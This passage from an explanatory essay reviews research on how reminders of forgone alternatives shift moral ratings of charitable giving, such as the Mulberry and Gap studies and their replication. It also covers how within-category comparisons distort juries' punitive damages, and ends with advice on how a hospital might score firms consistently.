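In Newman and Cain's third experiment, a shop owner called Mulberry spends millions to attract customers, either by giving to charity for the publicity or by advertising. Some participants also read a reminder that he could have chosen the other option. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *The tainted altruism effect*, repeated this experiment with 501 Americans after registering their methods and predictions. The ratings, again from 1 to 9, were as follows.

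| What people read | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| He gave to charity | 5.70 | 5.28 |
| He bought advertising | 6.34 | 6.76 |
| He gave to charity, but could have bought advertising | 6.53 | 6.56 |
| He bought advertising, but could have given to charity | 5.49 | 5.58 |

The replication confirmed the original pattern, with a larger penalty for giving to charity. Alcala and colleagues also confirmed the result about the two fundraisers, but they did not repeat the homeless shelter experiment, so we can't tell from their work whether its side-by-side result would hold up. They also asked about deception, and people thought Mulberry more deceptive when he gave to charity. People may therefore have penalised him partly because they suspected he was pretending to be generous, which is a more reasonable objection than a dislike of mixed motives.

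For anyone ranking organisations, the reminders matter most. An accurate one-sentence reminder of something less generous that Mulberry didn't do raised his rating for the donation by 0.83 points in the original study and 1.28 in the replication. An equally accurate reminder of something more generous that he didn't do lowered his rating for the advertising by about as much.

A company can choose its comparison in the same way. Newman and Cain told people about a Gap clothing range that gave half its profits to fight disease. When they pointed out that Gap kept the other half, people rated the company's morality at 5.93. When they also said that Gap didn't have to donate anything, the rating rose to 6.91. A press officer would mention that Gap didn't have to donate, and a campaigner would say that it could have given all the profits. Neither would be lying, but a buyer who heard only one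 would get a distorted view.

The comparisons people make without noticing can distort their judgement too. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, argue that people judging a case alone compare it with others of the same kind. People call an eagle large and a cabin small because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. In the same way, they judge a fraud against other frauds and an injury against other injuries. They can therefore penalise an outrageous fraud more heavily than a moderately bad injury, even if they would call the injury worse when they saw both.

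To test this, Sunstein and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in Texas who were eligible for jury service. Each person judged how much extra punishment a company deserved after it had already paid $500,000 in compensation, then compared that case with one of a different kind. For example, one pair included a case about a child who went to hospital after a safety cap failed and a case about a firm that sold repainted cars as new. As the researchers had predicted, judgements shifted when people compared physical injuries with financial losses.

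Comparing wrongs can help correct penalties that authorities set separately. Sunstein and colleagues found that American agencies' fines made sense within each agency's own field but not across fields. They propose commissions to look for such anomalies. Part of the problem is that people convert outrage into dollars differently, so two juries can agree about how bad a company's conduct was and still award very different sums.

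But comparisons across categories can also go wrong. Sunstein and colleagues report that people agree less about cases of different kinds than about cases of the same kind. They also think that comparing an injury with a fraud makes the difference in kind much more noticeable. That helps someone who had overlooked how much physical harm matters. It could mislead someone comparing a minor injury with a fraud that cost thousands of people their savings, because the label "physical injury" might keep them from seeing the scale of the fraud.

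The hospital can guard against these distortions by scoring each firm's conduct and writing down its reasons before it looks at the other firms. It can then compare all the firms with the same set of alternatives, including some that the hospital chose rather than the firms. If a score changes at that stage, the hospital should check that it has learned something about the firm's own conduct or options and isn't just reacting to a worse firm.
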